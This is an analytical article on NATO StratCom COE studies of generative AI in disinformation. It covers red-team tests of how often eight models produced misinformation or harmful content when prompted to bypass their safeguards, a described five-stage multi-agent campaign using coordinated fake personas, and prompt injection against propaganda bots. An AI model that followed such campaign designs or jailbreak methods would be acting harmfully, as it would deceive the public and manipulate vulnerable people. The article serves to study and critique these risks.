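# NATO StratCom Centre of Excellence research on generative AI and disinformation

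## The centre and its first assessment of generative AI

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence is an international military organisation in Riga, Latvia. It studies how governments, armed forces and their opponents use communication for political and military ends, trains officers and officials, and helps to write NATO doctrine. Much of its research concerns Russian propaganda. Since 2022 it has also studied generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request, and how this software affects people who spread disinformation and people who try to catch them.

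That work centres on the large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes and classifies text on request. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is an example. An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to change what a population believes or does. Many such operations use automated accounts, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. A script that reposts the same link every hour is an automated account but uses no generative AI, so the number of automated accounts is a poor measure of LLM use. Accounts that act together while appearing independent form a coordinated group.

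Jānis Sārts, the centre's director, thinks the aims of Russian operations have changed little. He told a Latvian podcast in December 2026 that in the 1970s the Soviet KGB worked out ways to exploit people's fears and doubts, according to Daily Baltic's *Sārts says AI is making Russian influence operations more complex* (2026). Social media made those methods more powerful, and he thinks AI is now doing the same.

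### Status and sponsors

The centre began work in January 2014. Estonia, Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom signed the founding memorandums that July, and NATO accredited it on 1 September. Accreditation did not place it inside NATO's command structure or under any other NATO body. The centre states on its website that it "does not therefore speak for NATO".

Thirty centres are partly inside NATO in this way. NATO cannot give them tasks, but it can ask for support and expects them to put its requests first, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *2026 COE Catalogue* (2026). Sponsoring nations fund them. The catalogue lists 17 participating countries for the Riga centre, 16 NATO members and Australia, and says Belgium is joining. Each participating country has one vote on a steering committee that approves the budget and the programme of work, and Latvia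 appoints the chair, according to NATO StratCom COE's *About us* page. The governments that fund the research therefore also decide what it covers, and several of them border Russia.

American participation is in some doubt. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in January that the Pentagon planned to reduce its role in NATO's 30 centres of excellence by not replacing staff when their postings ended. By June the United States had decided to leave about a dozen of them, according to Defence24's *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO*. The centres in Ankara and Vilnius are on the list, but it is unclear whether the one in Riga is.

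The centre's reports carry a disclaimer that each one "does not represent the opinions or policies of NATO or NATO StratCom COE". A headline that attributes a finding to NATO is therefore wrong, and even "the centre found" is shorthand for what the named authors concluded, sometimes working with a private company.

### The reports and the companies behind them

The main publications on generative AI up to November 2026 are these:

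- 21 December 2022: *Trends in AI from Red and Blue Team Perspectives*, on synthetic data and sentiment analysis.
- 5 June 2023: Fredheim (2023), *Generative AI and its Implications for Social Media Analysis*, with Markolo Research.
- December 2023: Fredheim (2023), *Verified Propagandists and the Hamas-Israel War*, with Markolo Research.
- 30 January 2024: Bergmanis-Korāts, Bertolin and colleagues (2024), *AI in Support of StratCom Capabilities*, with thanks to the company Logically.ai.
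- June 2024: NATO StratCom COE's *Hijacking Reality* (2024), on generative AI in Russian propaganda, the work of Osavul.
- 20 August 2024: Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts, *AI in Precision Persuasion*, on messages fitted to narrow audiences, with Trementum Research.
- 2025: Bergmanis-Korats, Vecmanis and colleagues (2025), *Virtual Manipulation Brief 2025*, on coordinated messaging across platforms.
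- April 2026: Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), *Beyond Spam Bots*, on automated campaigns, with Enkrypt AI.
- 17 November 2026: Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), *LLM grooming, measured*, on the sources that AI assistants cite to voters.

The companies' roles differ a good deal. Markolo Research's *Publications* page includes both of the 2023 briefs, and their author, Rolf Fredheim, publishes there under his own name, so the contractor and the researcher are hard to tell apart. Osavul sells an AI platform for monitoring the information environment. According to NATO StratCom COE, the platform supplied the Telegram coverage for the June 2024 brief and automatically identified hostile campaigns and the coordinated groups behind them. Osavul now promotes the brief on its website, in *NATO Virtual Manipulation Brief*, with a testimonial. It also advertises that its chief executive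 presented the findings at the Riga StratCom Dialogue, the centre's annual conference, where a dozen companies exhibited in 2025.

A company that sells detection benefits when governments believe there is a lot to detect. Osavul's figures may still be right, and a firm that works on Ukraine's information war every day may well see things that academics miss. But it has an incentive to report more campaigns, and outside readers can correct for that only with published rules for what counts as a campaign and an error rate. The same is true of the other vendors.

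### What Fredheim expected in June 2023

Fredheim's brief came out less than three months after GPT-4. It belongs to the Virtual Manipulation Briefs, a series that grew out of the centre's earlier counts of automated messages about NATO in the Baltic states and Poland. In January 2023, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* had already forecast that propagandists would very probably adopt the new models and that no reasonable countermeasure could fully prevent it.

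Fredheim expected LLMs to undermine the monitoring systems of the time, which looked for duplicated text, repetitive names, and profile pictures that did not match the account name. Duplicates are a good clue because a person running a hundred fake accounts has no time to write a hundred different messages. An LLM can write them at almost no cost, which removes the clue. Training a detector on the style of LLM text did not look promising either. OpenAI had released GPT-3, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and kept adjusting each of them, while other developers added their own models, so a detector might be tuned to a model that nobody used any more. Fredheim saw a consensus forming that reliable detection of LLM text might be impossible. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, added to the problem because their users can avoid the content filters of companies like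 OpenAI.

In the executive summary, Fredheim went further and wrote that LLMs make it "nearly impossible to distinguish between real and fake accounts". That does not follow from the argument about text, because an account can also be judged by how often it posts, how many followers it has, and whether it does anything except reply to strangers about politics. Fredheim used these same signs elsewhere in the brief to identify suspicious accounts.

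Fredheim also saw several openings for defenders, most of which depend on someone being careless. Commercial models refuse some requests, and a badly built bot posts the refusal. In spring 2023 analysts found large numbers of fake accounts by searching for phrases such as "As an AI language model". He thought this problem was manageable for operators but not trivial. Such searches find only the operators who failed to filter their output, so they don't show how many succeeded.

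Statistical patterns offered a subtler way to detect generated text. Emails from GPT tend to share greetings, sign-offs and paragraph lengths, which becomes noticeable only across thousands of messages. Fredheim cited a researcher who repeatedly asked GPT for a random number between 1 and 100 and got 42 about 10% of the time, compared with the 1% expected from an even draw. If a bot operator leaves such choices to the model, the skew could show up in the data.

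In prompt injection, an outsider writes a message that makes a model drop its instructions and follow new ones. Twitter users did this to a bot that promoted remote jobs with GPT-3. They got it to post absurdities and its own operating instructions, and the bot shut down after hundreds of people joined in. Fredheim suggested trying the same on suspected propaganda bots to make them reveal their targets and the views they were instructed to push. This can only work on a bot that reads and answers replies.

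Fredheim's last argument was about deterrence. OpenAI stored every interaction under US jurisdiction, so a state that used ChatGPT for propaganda would be giving evidence to American law enforcement. He concluded that organised operators could not use such systems for their main operations. The argument was weaker than it sounds even then, because the open-weight models in his own brief leave no logs for an American company to hand over. China-linked operators can also avoid American companies, since China's domestic AI tools are already good enough for gathering data and personalising content, according to Hybrid CoE's *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026). Nor did company monitoring deter every operator who used an American model. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had detected and countered a business that used its model Claude to run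 fake political personas for clients, according to *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*.

Fredheim left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI in the long run. The centre's later publications are more definite. By April 2026, after red-team tests in which researchers played the attacker, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia saw an "asymmetric advantage" for whoever builds the disinformation system.

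### The GPT-4 trial

The brief also demonstrates how those countering disinformation can use generative AI. Fredheim used GPT-4 to help sort 650,000 social media posts by content, relevance and attitude to NATO. This cost $130, or $0.0002 a post.

Fredheim first grouped the 650,000 posts into narratives, or sets of posts that tell roughly the same story, and sent only the most common narratives to GPT-4. This took nearly 3,000 requests, at a little over four cents each. One request per post would have cost about $28,000 at the same price. GPT-4 rated each narrative's relevance to European, NATO and Russian politics and security, identified the antagonist, and scored the attitude towards NATO, Russia, Ukraine and "the West" from -10 to 10. Fredheim counted a narrative as hostile if it scored -5 or lower for NATO. He called GPT-4 too slow and expensive for large-scale monitoring on its own,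 and proposed using its labels to train smaller specialised models.

The method does fix a real problem with older tools, which count negative words. Text about a military alliance tends to contain words like "war" and "guns" whatever the writer thinks of it. GPT-4 could score the attitude towards NATO specifically and set aside material that mentioned NATO only in passing, such as posts about allies sending aid to Turkey after the February 2023 earthquakes. In the resulting timeline, hostility peaked in September 2022, when President Putin announced mobilisation. Finland's accession in April 2023 drew much less reaction than earlier Russian threats might have suggested. Even on the day itself, hostile messages about weapons deliveries outnumbered those about Finland.

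Grouping posts also has a drawback, which Fredheim partly acknowledged. Every post gets the label of its group, so a post under the narrative "Finns celebrating that the country joined NATO" counts as friendly to the alliance whether its writer is cheering or sneering. The method also selects common narratives, which makes it less useful for early warning because new campaigns start small. Fredheim published no comparison between GPT-4's labels and those of human coders, so the trial showed how much this kind of analysis costs but not how accurate it is.

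### The rise in "troll" accounts

The brief describes accounts that Fredheim called trolls, which had few followers and anonymous profiles, posted often, stuck to politics, and appeared almost exclusively in the comments under other people's posts. They wrote roughly 1% of Russian-language Twitter posts that mentioned NATO at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 10% in November 2022 and again in March and April 2023.

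Fredheim offered two explanations and did not choose between them. Operators might have begun using LLMs to write replies that fit the conversation, or Twitter's moderation might have weakened under Elon Musk, who completed his purchase of the company on 27 October 2022.

The dates suggest that changes in moderation explain the first peak better than AI does. It came within weeks of the Twitter takeover, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AI cannot be ruled out, because developers could already use GPT-3, but the public did not yet have easy access to such tools. The second peak is harder to explain, because by spring 2023 moderation had changed and generative AI was widely available. Twitter had also just stopped labelling Russian state accounts and limiting their reach, and the brief shows how much such a decision can increase views without AI. Across eleven of these accounts,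 views per post rose by an average of 60%. The Russian foreign ministry's English-language account went from 440,000 to 1.3 million views a day, partly because it began posting more than twice as often.

Settling the question would take evidence about the posts themselves, and Fredheim reported no test of whether an LLM had written them. Ordinary automation had barely increased in the meantime. He estimated that automated accounts produced 24% of Russian-language tweets about NATO in the Baltics and Poland, up from 22% in the previous period. The tenfold rise is therefore good evidence that something changed on Twitter, but not that generative AI was the cause.

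### The 2024 article

Fredheim returned to the subject with James Pamment of Lund University in an article called *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations on social media*, which appeared online in the journal *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy* on 8 February 2024. It reuses much of the brief, including the remote-jobs bot and the argument about American logs, but its tone is noticeably cooler.

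Fredheim and Pamment argued that generative AI does nothing to hide how automated accounts behave, whereas the brief had described real and fake accounts as becoming nearly impossible to tell apart. Automated accounts still have to build an audience, post mechanically and interact with one another, all of which leaves data behind. Good text alone is also not enough to get the operator a result. They wrote that, for the time being, "the change is one of degree rather than paradigm".

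They were also doubtful about autonomous bots, because querying an LLM for every post was still slow and expensive, and the output was unpredictable. They thought operators would more likely generate a stock of LLM text, remove the unsuitable output, and have simple bots post from it at random. This would close two of the openings listed in the brief, since operators could delete refusals before they were posted and there would be no live model for prompt injection to hijack. The statistical patterns in the text would remain, and the article puts more weight on those. Defenders could, for example, run generative models themselves to learn what answers to common prompts look like and to produce training data for their own classifiers.

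On this account, the immediate danger was troll farms whose human staff used LLMs. Russia's interference in the 2016 US election had needed educated people who could write like native speakers. If an LLM does the writing, managers can hire for loyalty instead. This harms speakers of small languages most. They used to have some protection because few foreign operators were comfortable working in their languages. Fredheim and Pamment called mass-produced content in these languages probably the most pressing problem for diplomats.

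## Tests of targeted messages and automated campaigns

The centre has twice taken the attacker's role to test what an influence operation could do with an LLM. In a study published in August 2024, Haiduchyk and colleagues profiled groups of social media users and had AI models write messages to change their minds. In April 2026, Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia published a study that measured how often eight models produced material they are supposed to refuse, and described an automated system that could run a whole campaign. Neither study measured persuasion in a controlled experiment, though other researchers have done so.

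### Profiling people who disliked the farm protests

The 2024 experiment was about the farmers' protests in Europe. Haiduchyk and colleagues collected posts in German and Russian from the first three months of that year and gave their imaginary campaign the plausible goal of winning over people who disapproved of the protests. They worked with Facebook, X and VKontakte, a Russian social network, and left out TikTok because convincing video was still hard to generate.

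The researchers first needed to find ordinary users who disapproved of the protests. They removed accounts that showed signs of coordination, such as posting duplicates within minutes or dozens of similar posts a day. They then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the attitude of posts towards the protests specifically, much as Fredheim had used GPT-4 to score attitudes to NATO. This left 570 accounts on X, 594 on Facebook and 510 on VKontakte, from which the researchers gathered nearly 680,000 posts.

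To find out what these people discussed, the researchers used an OpenAI model that turns each post into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for posts with similar meanings. They then used a clustering algorithm to find dense groups of posts. This type of algorithm doesn't need the number of topics set in advance, and it treats posts that fit no group as noise. It produced 90 topics on Facebook, 115 on X and 163 on VKontakte, which the researchers merged by hand into broader ones. Farm protests were among the top five topics only on X. The Facebook users wrote more about the Greens and the governing coalition, Ukraine, Covid, Gaza and immigration, so there was less material on their view of farmers than the size of the dataset suggests.

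An assistant built on GPT-4o then divided the users into groups by opinion. Haiduchyk and colleagues did not ask it for traits like education, because it would have produced an answer even though the posts contained too little information. According to the assistant, the Facebook opponents of the protests cared about environmental rules and thought right-wing extremists had hijacked the movement. Those on X complained about disruption and lenient politicians, while those on VKontakte stressed law and order and supported government policy.

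The assistant then applied COM-B, a model that explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. For each of the three, it described the Facebook group's current state and what would have to change. It rated the group's grasp of environmental policy as strong but recommended teaching members more about the financial problems of small farmers. The group encountered farmers mostly through news and social media, which tied the protests to extremists, so the assistant proposed farm visits and stories about farmers with sustainable practices. Because the group wanted to protect the environment and democracy, the assistant recommended messages that stress the goals farmers share. The advice is reasonable, but a competent press officer could probably have given most of it without an analysis of 84,000 Facebook posts.

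The last step was to score the groups for agreeableness, a personality trait that covers how far people consider the needs of others. On a scale from -1 to 1, all three groups scored -0.5. The score probably carried almost no information, because the researchers had picked every account for its disapproval and then asked the model to judge agreeableness partly from negative sentiment. Language models also tend to produce some numbers more often than others, as Fredheim had noted a year earlier. The groups may still have been equally agreeable, but Haiduchyk and colleagues did not check the score, or any other part of the profiles, against a human reading of the accounts.

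### The messages, and which models refused

The researchers gave the profiles to three commercial models (GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet) and two open-weight models (Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok-1). They asked each model for "sensible" messages, which politely question the reader's view, and for confrontational ones meant to make the reader angry at the government.

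Gemini's sensible message for the Facebook group is the clearest example of the whole process because each part corresponds to something in the profile. It opens with praise for the reader's commitment to sustainability, then raises the question of whether strict environmental rules might also do harm. According to the message, farmers want fair conditions and have nothing against protecting the environment, but the rules raise their costs and cheap imports undercut them. It also includes a concession that there are radical voices, followed by the claim that most farmers simply want fair prices.

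Nobody had told Gemini how many of the protesters were extremists. It made up the reassuring claim about the majority because the task called for one. Haiduchyk and colleagues rightly saw this as a risk, since a model can write a fluent political argument without any facts to support it. However, the researchers' accounts of the Facebook group are inconsistent. In the COM-B analysis, the group has a strong understanding of environmental policy, but in discussing the message the researchers write that they described it as having "insufficient awareness" of environmental issues. If Gemini received that description, the message was based on the opposite of what the analysis had found about the group's knowledge.

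The confrontational messages were less impressive than the researchers thought. GPT-4o wrote an angry post for the X group, and they commented that it did exactly what they had asked. But the post attacks the government for letting farmers plunge everyone's lives into chaos, and it demands merciless consequences. A reader who disliked the protests would dislike them more after reading it, which is the opposite of the campaign's goal.

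The models differed most in what they refused:

- Claude 3 Sonnet declined the first, moderate request and kept declining after the researchers reworded it. It offered a neutral summary of the farmers' grievances instead.
- GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote both kinds of message and stopped only when the researchers asked for offensive and violent ones.
- Llama 3 and Grok-1 never refused. They produced obscene abuse of named European politicians, in the versions their developers had released and without any modification.

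The abusive posts were also poorly targeted. One attacks Herman Van Rompuy, who had left office as President of the European Council almost ten years earlier. Haiduchyk and colleagues conceded that such extreme posts might not do well on social media, but said the important point was that the models would write them at all.

The experiment showed that a small team with public posts and ordinary software could go from raw data to messages that address a particular audience's objections, and that most 2024 models would help. The researchers also called the messages "powerful", but they didn't show them to any readers or compare them with an untailored message, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the profiling made the messages any better.

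### Eight models and their scores

For its April 2026 report, *Beyond Spam Bots*, the centre worked with Enkrypt AI, an AI security company. The team sent each model a series of requests designed to get past its safeguards and measured the share that produced content against policy. The tests covered misinformation, harmful content such as help with crimes or weapons, and toxic language.

| Model | Developer | Misinformation | Harmful content | Toxic language |
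|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | Anthropic (US) | 5.75% | 0% | 0.91% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | 17% | 0.25% | 14.77% |
| Grok-4-Fast | xAI (US) | 34.25% | 3.75% | 7.73% |
| Mistral-Medium | Mistral (France) | 47.25% | 11.78% | 10.91% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba (China) | 60.75% | 0.5% | 13.63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google (US) | 71.25% | 3.5% | 20.91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 74.25% | 30.5% | 4.56% |
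| Open-weight model without safeguards | Huihui AI | 80% | 74.5% | 10% |

The main finding holds up. Every model produced some misinformation, and the differences between developers are very large. But several of Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's conclusions do not fit their own numbers.

The paper's claim that "Western-developed models demonstrate stronger resistance than alternatives" is true of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, but not of all Western models. Gemini, made by the American company Google, produced misinformation more often than the Chinese model Qwen and almost as often as DeepSeek. On harmful content, Qwen did better than Grok, Gemini and Mistral. The scores separate careful developers from less careful ones, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is.

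The report calls the Huihui AI model "abliterated", meaning that someone has deliberately removed its trained tendency to refuse. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia say such a model succeeds in 74–80% of cases "across all categories", but its score for toxic language was 10%, lower than that of GPT-5, Qwen, Mistral or Gemini. They treat its 80% for misinformation as the critical result, although the ordinary DeepSeek model reached 74.25% with its safeguards in place. The gap is larger for harmful content, but even there the effect of removing the safeguards is unclear because they give no score for the same model before the change.

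Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia do not state how many requests they sent or who judged the answers. The misinformation scores are all multiples of 0.25%, which would fit 400 requests per model. With that many requests, the three-point difference between Gemini and DeepSeek could easily be due to chance. The scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Plain requests succeeded 12% of the time and the most elaborate approach 48%, so an operator with little skill would do worse than the table suggests, and a very skilled one might do better.

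A more basic problem is that these numbers measure compliance, and a model that complies with a request for a false story may write a dull one. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the centre's test, Claude refused most often. The versions may have differed, but the comparison shows that a ranking by refusals is a poor guide to which model would do the most damage if it complied.

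The named commercial models all date from 2025, so the scores are also becoming outdated. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked several models to argue for conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused. Their test differed from the centre's, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's models have improved, but the 17% for GPT-5 can't be assumed to apply to its successors.

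### The automated campaign

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia go on to describe how an operator could combine such models into a system of several AI agents, programs that each carry out part of a task on their own. A central program coordinates them, and a shared memory holds targets, personas and results. The work runs in five stages:

1. Discovery, in which an agent looks for communities that seem susceptible.
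2. Persona generation, which creates fake people with consistent life stories.
3. Content crafting, which writes material to suit each persona.
4. Deployment, which posts the material and manages the accounts.
5. Evaluation, which measures the response and adjusts the earlier stages.

The personas work as a group. One poses as an insider with expert knowledge, another as a worried patient, and a third as a sceptic whose objections the others answer. An onlooker sees a debate that appears to reach a conclusion. This addresses the weakness Fredheim and Pamment pointed out in 2024, that good text alone doesn't make an account look real. The report contains no test of whether the personas would fool a platform, or of its claim that a combination of models would be more dangerous than any single one.

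Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia describe a seven-day automated campaign against a heart medication. On the first day, the system picked a Reddit forum for people with health anxiety, which had 120,000 members. Five personas began posting there, and the campaign then spread to X, Instagram and Facebook. When emotional posts did three times as well as analytical ones, the system shifted towards emotion. By the seventh day, they report, the campaign had reached over 85,000 people, 347 "authentic users" were repeating its claims, and searches for natural heart supplements had risen 35% in the target groups.

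The report does not say whether the campaign ran on real platforms or in a simulation. Some of its wording suggests a live operation. It states that the system "executed" the campaign and "achieved measurable behavioural change", and that the platforms' detection systems failed to stop it. But it introduces the account as a walkthrough that "illustrates" how the parts work together, and the executive summary leaves the account out, which is odd for the most alarming result in the report.

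*The Imperative for a Coordinated Defense*, Enkrypt AI's case study for potential customers, does not settle the question. It reports that "real users" echoed the campaign's talking points, but it also describes the project as turning a "theoretical risk" into an operational framework, and Chia calls the threat theoretical in a testimonial on the same page. The case study gives "350+" users instead of 347, and over 60,000 "engagement signals" instead of 85,000 people reached.

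If the campaign was live, the centre and its contractor secretly told anxious people false things about heart medicine, and some of those people may have stopped taking it. Such a test should have had an ethics review and a plan to correct the falsehoods afterwards, but the report mentions neither. If the campaign was a simulation, the 347 users were software, nobody's behaviour changed, and the figures show only what the designers assumed about people. Simulation is a respectable method when researchers disclose it. TechLetters' *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation*, a newsletter article from August 2026, reports a similar system that spread false stories about edible insects, and states that its audience was simulated.

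Even if the campaign was live, the results would prove less than the report claims. The 347 users are about 0.4% of those reached, and members of a health anxiety forum already worry about their medication. To attribute those posts to the campaign, the researchers would have needed a count from before it started or from a comparable forum it did not target, and the same applies to the searches. These numbers should not serve as evidence until the centre explains how it got them.

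### What happens when researchers measure persuasion

Much better evidence exists elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that the institute, a government body, has run dozens of studies of AI influence in two years, with over 80,000 participants.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions by text with either a model or an expert human persuader, and measured their views before and after on a 100-point scale. A control group chatted about something unrelated. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a separate test, the models raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence per person out of a possible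 pound, and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The models' advantage seems to come from quantity. They wrote almost 300 words per message, against about 50 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held them to human length and speed, they were only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Costello and colleagues likewise found that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. The centre is therefore right to worry about invented claims like Gemini's.

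But these were conversations with a median length of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Gemini's message to the Facebook group has fewer than 100 words in English and no statistics, so it lacks what made the models persuasive in the experiment. Most of the effect was also temporary. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

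The centre says its seven-day campaign changed behaviour, which is not the same as changing opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by Hackenburg and several of the same colleagues, found that AI could move people to act, but that its effects on attitudes and on actions did not necessarily go together. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after talking to a model. Arguments against a conspiracy theory had a large effect on what people wrote, while arguments for one had little. This is a reason for more caution about the 347 users who supposedly began spreading the campaign's claims.

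Covert persuasion has changed opinions much less than open debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had shifted by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation. The researchers concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power reported in the studies shows no sign of existing outside the laboratory.

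These findings don't rule out the centre's concern about fake crowds. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The conversation experiments mostly test a single AI that argues its case. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia worry about five invented characters who stage a debate and appear to settle it. Readers may well respond differently to apparent agreement than to argument, so the effect of these staged debates is worth testing with a comparison group.

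Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion, including messages fitted to the recipient and interactive conversations. All four changed attitudes, but the researchers found no evidence that microtargeting worked much better than a single generic message. This goes against the premise of the 2024 experiment, though it doesn't rule out a small benefit from tailoring, or a larger one for messages that answer a specific objection, as Gemini's did. If the finding holds for influence operations, an attacker could skip the 680,000 posts, the clustering and the COM-B analysis, and send everyone the same decent argument. Haiduchyk and colleagues could have tested this with little extra effort by showing Gemini's message to one group of German Facebook users who disliked the protests and an untailored message to another.

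## AI content in real influence operations

A propaganda post can come from an automated account, be written by an AI model, reach many people, or change what they think. These are easy to confuse, but each can happen without the others. The centre has counted automated posts for years and began counting AI content in 2024. It has sometimes reported how many people a campaign reached, but neither its 2024 reports nor its 2026 election study measured whether anyone changed their mind.

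Before 2024 the evidence consisted mostly of examples, which showed that someone had used AI but not how common its use was. Fredheim's December 2023 brief, for example, described fabricated images and synthetic audio aimed at political opponents during the Hamas-Israel war.

### AI posts about the farm protests

Before writing their own messages about the 2024 farm protests, Haiduchyk and colleagues looked for AI content in the German and Russian posts they had collected. This part of the study included TikTok posts. They ran an image detector on posts with pictures and a text detector on posts of at least 25 words. Many posts were too short and had no picture, so the researchers could not check them.

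| Platform | Collected | Screened | Flagged as AI | Flagged share of screened posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 25,094 | 15,624 | 548 | 3.5% |
| VKontakte | 25,403 | 22,178 | 478 | 2.2% |
| X | 11,060 | 5,811 | 58 | 1.0% |
| TikTok | 3,363 | 730 | 11 | 1.5% |

The detectors also flagged 14 Facebook advertisements and 8 on TikTok. Some of this material was ordinary politics or business. The far-right party AfD illustrated its Facebook advertisements with AI images attacking the German government and its green policies, and a cleaning company used AI in its marketing. One promoted post supporting the farmers ended with a note that the photo was not real, but did not mention that an AI model had probably written the text too. Most of the flagged TikTok advertisements seemed to be entirely AI-generated, and the pages behind them were anonymous or little known.

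About three quarters of the flagged German content was images, which people often post openly as AI creations, while the Russian content was split almost evenly between images and text. The counts therefore combine content from parties, companies, hobbyists and propagandists, and they don't measure how much AI content came from influence operations.

### How far to trust the detectors

The researchers chose their text detector, Scribbr, after testing several on 10 human and 10 AI texts each in German and Russian. In German, Scribbr recognised 7 of the 10 AI texts and raised no false alarms. In Russian, it recognised all 10 but also flagged one human text. A competitor, Hive Moderation, labelled every text in both languages as human, so it raised no false alarms but missed all the AI texts.

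Ten texts are too few to establish a low error rate. A detector that wrongly flags 26% of human texts would still pass ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10). By the usual 95% standard, ten texts with no errors are therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 26%. For Russian, where there was one error in ten, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 39%.

The real rate must have been much lower, or the detector would have flagged thousands of posts on Facebook alone. But even a low rate matters when people wrote most of the posts. At 2%, the detector would wrongly flag 300 of some 15,000 screened posts, more than half of the Facebook total. Haiduchyk and colleagues could not tell whether their rate was 2% or 0.2%. The image detector, also from Hive, did better, with one error in 50 images, so the German count is probably more reliable than the Russian one.

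The text detector also missed three of the ten German AI texts. The researchers excluded texts under 25 words, a limit they had set by testing Scribbr on 450 GPT-4o texts of different lengths. The average likelihood of AI authorship it gave was 68.4% for texts above 25 words and 34.4% for those below. The test included no human texts, so it didn't measure how often the detector mistakes human writing for AI.

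The true number could therefore be higher or lower than the count, but the data show no sign that AI content had flooded the debate by early 2024. Even if every Facebook flag was correct and the detectors missed 30% of AI posts, AI content would have made up about 5% of the screened posts.

### The Ukrainian wheat campaign

The clearest case of manipulation in the data was a set of 23 Facebook posts claiming that Ukrainian farm products contained dangerous pesticides. The detector flagged all of them. Haiduchyk and colleagues then found 211 more posts with similar wording on Facebook, VKontakte and X, and versions in French, Dutch and Romanian. Some accounts published the same text within the same minute. Posts from early March 2024 carried identical screenshots of a genuine article from May 2023, and the researchers reasonably doubted that a ten-month-old article would suddenly attract so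 much attention.

This is good evidence of coordination but much weaker evidence of AI. The 23 posts had identical messages, so the detector in effect scored one text 23 times, and any error would apply to all of them. Some of the similar posts received lower scores, and the researchers assumed that somebody had edited the AI text. That may be true, but under this assumption both high and low scores count as signs of AI.

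The campaign also made little use of LLMs' main strength, producing varied text. Fredheim had feared in 2023 that LLMs would end duplicated text, but these operators pasted the same text repeatedly, and the researchers caught them because of it. The researchers did not report how many people saw the posts.

Two smaller cases have similar gaps. In one, accounts posted identical praise for the farmers six seconds apart and mentioned AUF1, an Austrian far-right website. Accounts posting such messages also shared links to Russia Today, so their sympathies are fairly clear. The timing suggests automated posting but doesn't show who wrote the text. The other case was a TikTok page called Nachrichten Deutschland, which produced news videos with cut-out photos of politicians and an unchanging voice. Haiduchyk and colleagues compared it to a pro-Kremlin network of 300 TikTok channels that other investigators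 had exposed. The videos looked alike, but the researchers showed no connection between the page and the network.

### An AI network with few readers

Osavul prepared the centre's June 2024 brief, which covers November 2023 to early May 2024. According to NATO StratCom COE, Osavul found 17 coordinated groups across 344 sources, mainly on Telegram and X. Two thirds were in Russian, and the rest were in English, French and Finnish.

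One fully automated group consisted of 130 Telegram channels and 13 websites, all in Russian. Its software copied political news from large sites, and an LLM added articles that followed a common template and often contained invented facts. Each Telegram post linked to one of the websites and to two other channels in the group, in combinations that rarely repeated. This let the channels promote one another at almost no cost.

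The promotion does not seem to have worked well. The network had 4,675 Telegram subscribers, about 36 per channel. Its websites had around 50,000 visitors a month in total, but the traffic rose and fell so sharply that Osavul considered it inauthentic, so some of those visitors may not have been people. The same brief describes three English-language groups that impersonated American politicians and celebrities such as Mel Gibson and Tucker Carlson. Their 46 channels had an audience of 438,492, nearly 100 times the AI network's Telegram following. The groups attracted people with famous names and right-wing politics, then tried to scam them out of money.

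Osavul also found bots on X and Facebook that argued with users and staged conversations with each other. Its analysts found a group of them by searching for AI refusal messages, much as Fredheim had described, then read the accounts' other posts and found AI-generated comments without refusals. Some bots commented on photos. When the analysts asked LLaVA, a model that can describe images, about one of these photos, its wording was close to the bot's.

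The brief doesn't say how many of these bots there were or how many people read their posts. The closest it comes to showing an effect is an X user who repeated a narrative five months after a pro-Russian bot network launched it, but the user could have picked up the idea elsewhere in that time.

### Why fewer automated posts may not mean less AI

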